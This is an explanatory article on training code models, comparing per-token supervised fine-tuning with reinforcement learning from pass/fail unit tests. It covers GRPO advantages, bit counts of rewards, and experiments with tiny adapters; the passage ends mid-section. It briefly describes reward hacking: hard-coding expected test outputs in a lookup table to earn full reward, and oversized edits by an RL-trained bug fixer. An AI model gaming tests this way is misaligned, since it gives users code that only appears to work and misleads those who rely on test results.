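# Supervised and reinforcement learning for code: how much a pass/fail test result teaches compared with per-token targets

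## How a model is trained on code, by example and by test

Language models learn to write computer programs in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take example programs and adjust the model to assign higher probability to each piece of them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own programs, developers run them against tests, and training makes the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely. Developers usually use both methods, one after the other. The two differ greatly in how much they give the model to learn from. An example program supplies a right answer for every piece, while a test result is often a single pass or fail for the whole program, however long.

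A very small function is enough to show the difference. The task is to write `median(xs)`, which returns the middle value of a list of numbers, and one attempt at it looks like this:

```
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s)//2]
```

The function sorts the list into `s` and returns the element halfway along. A unit test is a small check that runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. This task has three:

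- `median([3,1,2]) == 2`
- `median([5]) == 5`
- `median([4,1,3,2]) == 2.5`

The attempt passes the first two tests and fails the third. The median of an even-length list is the average of its two middle values, here 2 and 3, but the function returns 3 instead of 2.5. It sorts correctly and handles odd-length lists correctly, but it is missing the even-length case.

### Learning from an example program

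A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces such as `def`, `sorted` or a bracket. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a program, it draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

For SFT, developers need a correct program to imitate. One for the median task is:

```
def median(xs):
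    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s)//2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m-1] + s[m]) / 2
```

Write x for the task description and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of this program. The supervised loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, given all the earlier correct tokens. If the model gives probability 0.9 to `sorted` in the second line, that token adds only 0.1 to the loss. If it gives 0.05 to `if` in the fourth line, because it gave more probability to returning `s[m]` straight away, that token adds 3.0. The update pushes on the correct token's score, before the scores become probabilities, in proportion to one minus the token's probability, which is 0.1 for `sorted` and 0.95 for `if`. Because every position has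 a target, the loss identifies where the model would have gone wrong without anyone having to mark the place.

The weakness of this loss is that it measures resemblance to the reference. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a training method for several programming languages, criticises such training for favouring code that looks like the reference over code that runs. In the median task, a correct program that calls Python's own `statistics.median` shares few tokens with the reference, while most of the tokens in the short, faulty attempt above match it.

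### Learning from a test result

RL uses no reference program. The model writes a complete attempt (a rollout), the computer runs it, and the attempt receives a reward r, typically 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi et al., 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, recommends running the code as the main source of reward for code generation whenever tests exist. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai et al., 2026) calls RL from unit tests "the common recipe" for training code models after their initial pretraining. The same method is also used for tasks much larger than writing a median function. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), the model works on a real software repository for up to 200 turns, and the reward depends on whether a single test script passes at the end.

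There is an obvious mathematical difficulty. Training adjusts a model by following slopes, and a test result has no slope: a program either passes or it doesn't. The way round it is to differentiate the model's probabilities and leave the tests alone. The quantity to increase is the expected reward,

J = Σ p(y | x) r(y), summed over all possible programs y.

Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, the gradient of J is the average, over programs sampled from the model, of

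r(y) · ∇ log p(y | x)

and log p(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the program's tokens, the same sum that appears in the supervised loss. In practice nobody sums over all possible programs; a handful of samples stands in for the average. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of his course on post-training, describes the recipe in words: for each token, compute the direction that makes it more likely, then scale by how good it was.

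When r is 0 or 1, a failed program contributes nothing to the gradient. RL methods therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from r, and the result is called the advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of the program's tokens, and a negative one lowers it. Subtracting the baseline also makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the program being scored, because ∇ log p averages to zero over the model's own samples.

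### The advantage in a group of eight

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, takes the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same task. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how well an attempt is going at each token. *DeepSeekMath* dispensed with it, partly to save memory and partly because such a network is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. GRPO instead samples a group of G rollouts, scores them, and gives rollout i the advantage

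Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Take eight attempts at the median task, of which two pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing program then has the advantage (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the general form for 0/1 rewards. If a fraction p of the group passes, a passing rollout has the advantage √((1−p)/p) and a failing one −√(p/(1−p)). For groups of eight this gives:

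| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 makes no difference, since dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale; *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) uses ±1 rewards and gets the same advantage for a pass, the square root of fails over passes. Implementations differ slightly in how they calculate the standard deviation. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of the eight used above, so the two advantages become +1.62 and −0.54. Full GRPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, to limit how far one batch of rollouts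 can move the model. Lambert notes that with a single update per batch, this ratio is always 1, so clipping has no effect.

In the top and bottom rows of the table, where all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. If the pass rate, the probability that a rollout passes, is p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1−p)⁸, which is 10% at a pass rate of one in four and 92% at one in a hundred. On a pool of 37,970 mathematics problems, Koyluoglu found that an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model scored either zero or eight out of eight on 51.4% of them, so about half the computation spent on generating answers would have produced no update. Koyluoglu's method reduces this waste by choosing tasks likely to give mixed results. On a code task where only a full pass earned the reward, it matched the best accuracy of random selection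 with 63% of the rollouts.

### What each method does with the faulty median

SFT trains the model on each token of the correct program and doesn't use the faulty one. The token to which the model gave the lowest probability has the strongest effect on the update, and that token is plausibly the `if` that separates odd-length lists from even-length ones.

Under GRPO, the faulty program is one of the six failures and has an advantage of −0.58. As *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points out, GRPO applies that one number to the log-probability of every token in the output. The update lowers the probability of the faulty line, `return s[len(s)//2]`, but also of `s = sorted(xs)`, which is correct, and `def median(xs):`, which any solution needs. The program passes two of the three tests, yet it gets the same result as one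 that crashes on the first line. Working out which parts of an attempt caused its success or failure is called credit assignment, and a single reward for the whole program does nothing to solve it within that program.

The other seven rollouts offset some of the damage. Suppose all eight programs begin with the same two lines. The two passing programs push the sorting step up by 2 × 1.73 and the six failing ones push it down by 6 × 0.58, which cancels exactly if every token counts equally. (The original GRPO formula divides each program's sum by its length, so if the failing programs are shorter, as the faulty median is, their tokens weigh more and the sorting step loses a little.) If both passing programs sort the list but only three of the six failures do, the sorting step gets a net push upward of 3.46 − 1.73 = 1.73. So RL can learn that sorting is a good idea, but only by comparing complete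 rollouts that sort with complete rollouts that don't, whereas SFT got the same information from one example.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely. A pass/fail result can carry at most one bit, however long the program is. Researchers call such a signal sparse, and they call a signal with a score for every step or token dense.

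The single result also leaves out everything the tests do not check. A program that looked up the three expected answers would earn a 1, and so would a repair that rewrote half a function to fix one line. When Zhan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to fix bugs, with the unit-test result as the only reward, the average edit on the training tasks grew from 3.94 lines to 8.28 once the pass rate had begun to level off.

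### Why developers use both, and in that order

*DeepSeekMath* notes that SFT and GRPO share one form of gradient. Both add up ∇ log p over the tokens of a text, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1 and the text comes from a dataset. In GRPO the coefficient is essentially the advantage, and the text comes from the current model.

Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it has just produced itself. During SFT, the model learns to predict each token that follows correct text written by someone else. In use, it has to continue its own text, mistakes included, and on-policy training gives it practice at this. *DeepSeekMath* provides some evidence that this matters, though in mathematics and with a small model of 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on correct answers sampled once from the starting model, and another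 on correct answers sampled afresh from the model as it trained. The two performed about equally well early on, but the second was clearly better later.

Current coding models go through both kinds of training in sequence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist for each domain, including coding, first by fine-tuning and then by RL with GRPO. Distillation, which trains one model to match the outputs or token probabilities of others, then merged more than ten of these specialists. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a similar sequence of SFT, RL in which unit tests run on the model's programs, and distillation into a single model.

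SFT comes before RL because RL compares the attempts within a group, and a model that almost never passes produces groups of eight failures, with nothing to compare. *ExecCritic* (2026), on training a model to write tests for software bugs, explains that starting with SFT helps because imitation makes the model competent enough for its attempts to have different outcomes, which RL can then learn from. The Qwen developers also estimated pass rates beforehand and removed tasks that were too easy, along with failures that were merely noise.

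*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) measured what each stage added. The original model, a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, scored 21.7% of the available points on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. SFT on 1.2 million worked solutions, repeated three times, raised its score to 46.7%. GRPO then raised it to 48.5% after 39 steps of 1,024 rollouts each, with a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. Without SFT, 30 steps of RL on the original model raised its score to only 24.9%.

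Ficek and colleagues suspect that the reward itself limited the RL stage, since a rollout of up to 255,000 tokens of reasoning and code received only one number at the end. That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the reward's effect. The SFT stage had a denser signal, but it also used worked solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model that scores 55.3% on the same contest. The RL stage had 2,847 problems and relied on attempts the model could already produce.

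## How much a test result tells compared with a reference program

Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, argues that code suits supervised learning better than RL. Zhao criticises the pass/fail reward for being a single bit, for not showing where or why a program failed, and for being easy to earn by hard-coding, which means writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Zhao compares this reward to a filter that accepts or rejects finished programs, whereas supervised training shows the model the right answer at every step.

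The faulty median function from the previous section illustrates the third complaint. Testing it on `[4,1,3,2]` gives the input, the expected answer (2.5) and the answer the function returned (3). A programmer could probably find the mistake from those three facts, but the reward of 0 includes none of them. As Zhao puts it, RL on code has access to the same compilers and tests as everyone else, but reduces their diagnostics to one number. So part of the information is lost because of how developers choose to build the reward. Zhao accepts that richer rewards narrow the gap, though they require engineering work for each domain.

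A program can game any finite test suite, including the three median tests, by storing the expected outputs in a lookup table and returning a default for every other input. Zhao's paper uses the same construction, for another purpose, to prove that for any finite list of inputs and any yes/no answers to them, some program gives exactly those answers. The paper first lists program testing as one-sided evidence, which can refute a program but never confirm it. That is accurate for ordinary unit tests, but the paper later counts test suites among the verifiers that settle correctness outright.

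Zhao doesn't measure any of this. One of the stronger claims, that RL on code breaks down when the reward is reduced to a single number, fits poorly with Ficek and colleagues' results on programming-contest problems. They found that a 0/1 reward produced small gains both with and without SFT beforehand. The "single bit" claim can be checked with arithmetic, though.

### Counting the bits

Information theory measures the information in an outcome by how unexpected it was. If a model gave an outcome probability p, learning that it happened provides −log₂ p bits. A coin toss provides 1 bit, a one-in-eight event provides 3, and a certain event provides none. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their bits add. The supervised loss in the previous section is the same sum with natural logarithms, so dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. In that section, the token `sorted`, at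 probability 0.9, provides 0.15 bits, and the unexpected `if`, at 0.05, provides 4.3.

A test result has two possible values. If the pass rate is p, a pass carries −log₂ p bits and a fail carries −log₂(1−p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average, known as the entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

| Pass rate p | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average, H(p) | Rollouts needed per bit |
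|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.42 | 0.811 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.469 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 88 |

The limit of one bit therefore applies to the average. A pass on a task the model solves once in a thousand rollouts carries about 10 bits, but the other 999 results carry almost nothing. A task the model passes 99% of the time gives as little information on average as one it passes 1% of the time. H(p) is also an upper limit, because the results give the model less information if it can already tell which of its programs are likely to fail.

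### The argument from low pass rates

These formulas support a stronger criticism of RL when applied to training as a whole. Suppose the answer to a task is one token long. Supervised training provides the right token, which carries −log₂ p bits, while RL provides only whether the model's guess was right, which carries H(p) bits on average. An untrained model that picks at random among 100,000 tokens has a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, so it gets 16.6 bits from the right token and an average of about 0.0002 bits from the pass/fail result.

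Proponents of the argument take scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's performance to the computation used on it, to suggest that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate requires about the same amount of computation. If so, going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much computation as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and most of training happens at pass rates where a test result provides almost no information. RL then compares well only during a small part of training, at the end. That part looks much larger on a graph with the pass rate running evenly from 0 to 1, where RL even seems to come out ahead above one half. RL also gets fewer samples from the same amount of computation, because it has to generate a complete attempt before it receives a result.

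If this is right, RL should work only on models that are already fairly good, which is another reason to do SFT first. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty should also help, as should training a game-playing system against an opponent of its own strength, which keeps its chance of winning near one half.

The comparison has a flaw, however. The quantity −log₂ p is the surprise of one particular outcome, the one where the right token happens to be a token with probability p. H(p) is an average over outcomes. For a fair comparison, both have to be averages. Take three possible answers, to which the model gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Learning which one is right yields, on average,

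0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits

If the model instead draws a guess from the same probabilities and learns only whether the guess was right, a guess with probability p brings H(p) bits, and the average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.91 bits

When there are only two possible answers, a pass/fail result gives as much information as the right token, because "wrong" identifies the other answer. RL can never give more information in this setting, since anyone who knows the right token also knows whether the guess was right. The correction therefore doesn't change the conclusion, but it removes the region above one half where RL had seemed better.

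The assumption about computation is shakier. Scaling laws describe losses, and they don't show that each tenfold rise in pass rate under RL takes the same increase in computation. The error rate may instead fall by a constant factor with each such increase. Training would then spend much of its time at pass rates between 90% and 99.9%, where the test result and the correct label both give little information.

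Programs favour RL somewhat more than single tokens do, because many different programs can be correct and a reference is only one of them. A model that has learned the reference for `median` may still be unable to determine whether its own version, which calls `statistics.median`, is also correct. A perfect reasoner could work that out from the reference, but the test result can give new information to a model with limited reasoning ability.

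### Bits per token on long tasks

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates how inefficient long rollouts are in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, each token can provide at most about 16 bits of information. Accounting for how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits. Ord estimates 3 bits per token for most of the run, because a model well into pretraining can predict much of the text from context.

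For RL, Ord bases his estimate on the length of the reasoning that models write before they answer. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, used about 12,000 tokens per problem in a mathematics competition, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. At more than 10,000 tokens per rollout and at most one bit per result, RL provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software and research tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a rollout takes a million output tokens, so RL provides less than one bit per million tokens. Overall, he estimates that the information gained per hour of training falls by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The contest rollouts of Ficek and colleagues, at up to 255,000 tokens, would fall between his two cases.

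Ord's own caveats in the Oxford AIGI essay limit what these ratios show. The ratios compare the most a model could learn from each token, which may be well above what it does learn, so a method with a higher maximum doesn't necessarily teach the model more. Bits also differ in value. Whether a program works nearly always matters to someone who wants working programs, while much of what pretraining teaches is as useless as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Even a low maximum may be enough. A run of 320,000 rollouts provides at most 320,000 bits, and experiments with very small adapters suggest that this can be plenty.

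A finer score could carry more information than a pass/fail result. Ord points out that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

Ord still thinks a factor of a million probably matters in practice, and he guesses that it makes models' abilities narrower. RL can take a system far beyond human ability at one task, as DeepMind's Atari and Go programs showed, but training on one Atari game usually made learning another harder. Pretraining, by contrast, covers every subject people write about. Ord therefore expected models that depend more on RL to improve on the tasks developers pick and to show fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. The bit counts alone can't confirm this hypothesis, because they measure how much a model could learn but not how widely it could apply what it learned.

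Ord wrote when progress from pretraining seemed to have become very slow, but that has since changed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's figures that the prediction loss of its models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Developers have therefore added RL to a pretraining stage that is also improving quickly.

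### The median function in bits

If the reference program for `median` is 40 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, each token carries 1 bit and the whole program carries 40 bits.

The assumed probability is close to what OpenAI measures on real code. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reports the log-perplexity of the company's models on a fixed dataset, taken from OpenAI's codebase, that the models did not train on. Log-perplexity is the supervised loss averaged over the tokens, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. It is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, or 1.43, 1.31 and 1.10 bits per token. The last figure corresponds to a typical probability of 0.47. Code is evidently more predictable than the general text behind Ord's 3 bits, but the difference is only about a factor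 of three, which is small compared with a factor of 10,000.

A second measurement is lower. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the start-up Magic, reports about 0.20 bits per byte for several openly available models on private code. At that rate, the 127-character reference for `median` would carry 25 bits. Even this is probably too high, because a current model has seen this function many times. Forty bits is a reasonable figure for a program of this length that the model has not seen before.

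For the test result, suppose the model's faulty program is also 40 tokens long and has exactly one wrong token. (The real attempt needs extra lines, which makes the repair harder.) If every token is equally likely to be the wrong one, locating it takes log₂ 40 = 5.3 bits. One test result gives at most 1 bit on average, and 0.81 bits at the pass rate of one in four from the earlier example. At that rate, the model would need at least seven results to locate the fault, even if every bit helped locate it. Choosing the right replacement from 100,000 tokens could take up to 16.6 more bits.

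A good model starts with some prior knowledge of which tokens are likely to be wrong. *Leveraged Learning* (Chernowitz, 2026) works out how much such knowledge can help. In the smallest case, a learner has to predict the answers to two yes/no questions. Without prior knowledge, it needs to be told both answers, at 1 bit each. If it knows beforehand that the answers differ, one answer settles both questions. Chernowitz calls the ratio of uncertainty removed to bits received the leverage, which here is 2. The answer still carries only 1 bit, which is enough because knowing that the answers differ had already cut the four possible combinations to two.

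A programmer who knows that people writing a median function usually make mistakes on even-length lists could find the faulty line from a "fail" result alone. GRPO penalizes every token of a failed program equally and has no step for making this inference. Any further benefit from the result has to come from what the model has already learned, for instance if an update on one median program also changes how it handles even-length lists in other functions.

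### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO can also waste the little information it receives, since a group whose rollouts all pass or all fail leaves the model unchanged. With K independent rollouts, all pass with probability p^K and all fail with probability (1−p)^K, so the chance of an empty group is

p^K + (1−p)^K

| Pass rate p | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
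| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Larger groups help a lot when the pass rate is one in ten but hardly at all when it is one in a thousand, where even a 50% chance of seeing a pass requires 693 rollouts. *DRIFT* (2026), a training method that treats tasks differently by difficulty, uses the same formula to define medium difficulty. At least 83.2% of groups of eight contain both passes and failures when the pass rate is between 0.2 and 0.8, compared with 57% when it is 0.1 or 0.9.

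A group in which every sample fails still carries a little information, which GRPO discards. At a pass rate of 0.01, eight failures carry 0.12 bits, since there was an 8% chance that at least one sample would pass.

Such groups can also weaken the rest of the batch. *Selective Rollout* (2026) trained a model on multi-step tasks and found that about 40% of the rollouts in each update had zero advantage. Its loss was averaged over all rollouts, so these added nothing to the sum but still increased the divisor. A rule that stopped some rollouts partway lowered their share to about 28% and made the gradient 1.16 times larger.

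It is harder to tell whether empty groups hold back the final model. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at several points during training and found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance. But a weaker model also gets no correct rollout on more problems, so the correlation doesn't show whether empty groups cause the weaker performance or result from it.

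*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems on which nearly every rollout fails. On a hard set of problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35%, even with 16 attempts at each. The paper proposes giving the model the first part of a correct solution and adjusting the length of that part so that about half the attempts succeed. This made many of the unsolved problems learnable. At that success rate, each test result provides nearly one bit of information, but the method needs a reference solution, which RL was meant to make unnecessary.

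### Per-token loss and per-token information

Developers sometimes sample programs from a model, keep the ones that pass the tests, and fine-tune the same model on those. The only new information in each program is that it passed, because the model wrote every token itself. Training still uses the ordinary supervised loss, with a target at each position, and the loss on a 40-token program might well add up to 40 bits. The total loss therefore overstates how much new information the model receives.

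The amount can be worked out exactly. Suppose the model writes program y with probability p(y | x) and its pass rate is p. Among the passing programs, y appears with probability p(y | x)/p. Filtering has therefore multiplied the probability of every passing program by the same factor, 1/p, and the filtered programs differ from the model's usual output by

log₂(1/p) bits

At a pass rate of one in four, a passing result gives 2 bits of information, whether the program has 40 tokens or 4,000. Finding one passing program takes four rollouts on average, so a method that keeps only passing programs gets 0.5 bits per rollout. The full test results would give H(0.25) = 0.81 bits per rollout. The other 0.31 bits come from the failures, which this method discards.

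The same reasoning applies to GRPO, even though one update can change billions of weights. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) splits the gradient into the advantage of each rollout and the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. The second part can be computed from the model and its programs before any tests are run, so the test results affect only the first. Eight pass/fail results therefore provide at most 8 bits, however long the programs are.

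The limit is lower still for a mathematics problem with one right answer. If eight rollouts give eight different answers, at most one is right, so there are only nine possible patterns of results, which carry at most log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits. This lower limit doesn't apply to code, because eight different programs can all be correct.

When a model trains on programs from another source, the tokens are outside information. In the SFT stage of Ficek and colleagues, the model imitated worked solutions from a stronger model and could learn something from each token. In the *DeepSeekMath* comparison, the researchers trained a model on its own correct answers. This training also used a supervised loss on every token, but the only outside information was which answers were right.

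### What the supervised bits are about

Even when the tokens do come from outside, many of their bits have little to do with whether the program works. The reference for `median` calls its sorted list `s` and its middle position `m`. It could have used `ordered` and `mid`, and a model that predicted those names would have a higher loss. *SynCoBERT* (2021), on training models to represent code, notes that a programmer can rename an identifier (a variable, function or class name) without affecting the program's logic. *INSPECT* (2023) cites an estimate that identifiers make up as much as 70% of source code.

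How unpredictable a kind of token is matters more than how common it is, because predictable tokens carry few bits. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) provides some evidence about which tokens are unpredictable. It studies watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in a model's output. The researchers had a model write short Python programs and selected the tokens about which it had been most uncertain. As they raised the uncertainty threshold, names rose from 26% to 63% of the selected tokens. Reserved words such as `if` and `return`, which mostly control what a program does next, rose only from 12% to 20%, and indentation almost disappeared.

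Some choices of name affect correctness, though. Once a program has defined `s` and `xs`, returning an element of one rather than the other decides whether the answer is right. So probably less than 63% of the uncertainty concerns style. Even if the full 63% did, about 15 of the 40 bits in the median reference would be left, compared with at most one bit on average from a test result.

The comparison is therefore less lopsided than 40 to 1, but the supervised loss doesn't distinguish those 15 bits from the other 25. It trains the model to use the name `m` as well as to handle the even-length case. The name doesn't affect the test result, and if the tests are sound, whatever fraction of a bit the result carries is about whether the program works.

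## Experiments with very small adapters: why few bits can be enough

If RL gives a model only a few hundred thousand bits of information, the change it makes to the model should fit into that many bits. Researchers can test this by freezing the model's weights and training only a small set of added numbers, called an adapter. If a tiny adapter learns as much from RL as the whole model does, RL can't be giving the model much information.

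### Fitting the lessons of RL into an adapter

A language model stores most of what it has learned in large matrices of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each matrix W as it is and adds a correction:

W′ = W + γBA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, B is a single column of 4,096 numbers, A is a single row of 4,096, and their product is a matrix the same size as W. Training adjusts only these 8,192 numbers, while γ is a constant that sets the scale. At rank r, B has r columns and A has r rows, which allows more varied corrections.

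Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares adapters of various ranks with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. In one RL experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times that limit. The researchers therefore expected rank 1 to be enough, and it matched the best accuracy of full fine-tuning, as it also did with a Qwen model on a larger and harder set of problems.

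Under SFT, low-rank adapters did run out of capacity. They matched full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. Training text usually carries around one bit per token, so 320 worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each contain about as many bits as the entire RL run. That overstates what the model has to store, because it is the number of bits needed to memorize every word, and a model can learn to solve problems without memorizing the solutions.

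The limit of one bit per attempt applies to policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, not necessarily to all RL. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a method that also trains the model to predict its environment could get more information from each attempt. For code, this might mean predicting what a program will print.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the adapter far smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses the correction

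W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the few directions in which W acts most strongly. Each P is a fixed random matrix that mixes those directions. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which set how much of each mixture to add. Many layers can share the same numbers, so a single parameter can adjust the whole model.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematical word problems, once with GRPO and once with SFT:

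| Parameters trained | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL did to reach the same accuracy. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The RL run made four attempts at each problem in each of three passes through the data, for a total of 90,000 attempts. Each attempt could provide at most one bit, so the upper limit for the run was 90,000 bits, more than 400 times what the adapter could store.

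The gain of 15 points is probably overstated. Elsewhere in the paper, a baseline taken from earlier work puts the same untrained model at 88.2% on the same benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from giving answers in the expected form. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Training 13 parameters on a harder dataset raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%.

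The comparison with SFT also changes both the density of the signal and the source of the training text. SFT imitated solutions from a dataset, whereas RL used the model's own attempts. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on text the model had written itself, so the gap between the columns can't be attributed to signal density alone.

A model can learn to solve word problems with a 26-byte update, and the researchers suggest this is because it already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Two of their observations fit this explanation. Larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best performance, and Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

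### The same test on code

The RL experiments in both of these studies used only mathematics problems. Anantha, Levato and Price (2026), in *BoostLoRA*, also tried TinyLoRA on code. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 374 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, with a 0/1 reward from running the programs. They then tested it on other MBPP tasks and on HumanEval, a Python benchmark not used in training.

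| Method | Parameters trained | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 49.8% | 72.6% |
| TinyLoRA | 16 | 50.6% | 63.4% |
| TinyLoRA | 252 | 52.2% | 64.0% |
| TinyLoRA | 8,064 | 52.6% | 64.6% |
| TinyLoRA | 129,024 | 54.4% | 67.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 3.09 billion | 50.4% | 57.9% |
| BoostLoRA | 12 in each of 20 rounds | 57.2% | 80.4% |

The mathematics result doesn't carry over well to code. With 16 parameters, the same model gained 4.9 points on GSM8K but only 0.8 on MBPP, and every adapter made it worse on HumanEval. Too few parameters can't be the cause, because full fine-tuning did worse than every adapter on both coding benchmarks. The small training set is a more likely cause. The researchers compare the drop after full fine-tuning to one that others saw after SFT on a narrow set of programs.

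The paper's own method, BoostLoRA, did much better with very few parameters. After each round, it merges the adapter into the model, finds the training tasks the model still fails, and trains a new 12-parameter adapter on only those tasks, using directions that earlier rounds didn't use. Over 20 rounds it trains 240 parameters, slightly fewer than the 252 in one of the single adapters, but its MBPP score is five points higher. The HumanEval figure is a peak, and the score later settled at around 79%. The extra rounds also gave the model more attempts to learn from, so the choice of tasks and directions doesn't explain all of the improvement.

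A much larger experiment shows more clearly how small an RL update for code can be. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used 504,885 programming tasks with unit tests and tasks from three other domains. They first trained an ordinary rank-64 adapter with RL. They then used on-policy distillation to train a TinyLoRA adapter to reproduce the resulting model's behavior, and rounded each TinyLoRA parameter to one of five values. Across the four domains, the compressed adapter kept 84% to 97% of the rank-64 adapter's accuracy.

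The aim was to prove that the model had learned something general. An update that takes few bits to describe has little room to memorize individual training tasks, so its accuracy on new tasks can't be much lower than on the old ones. If the description takes C bits and there are m training tasks, the main term of the possible drop is

√(C ln 2 / 2m)

For programming, this term was 7 to 8 percentage points. Solving for C gives roughly 7,000 to 9,000 bits, so most of what RL had taught the model about half a million programming tasks fits into about one kilobyte for anyone who already has the original model.

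However, the tiny adapter learned this from a teacher that scored every token. When Zhu and colleagues trained it with RL instead, the accuracy they could guarantee was 15% lower on average across the domains. So RL isn't necessarily a good way to train a very small adapter, even though the adapter can hold most of what RL on code produces.

### Whether the bit count is the reason

Small adapters were enough for RL, as expected from the bit count. By the same reasoning, a reward that supplies more bits should need a larger adapter.

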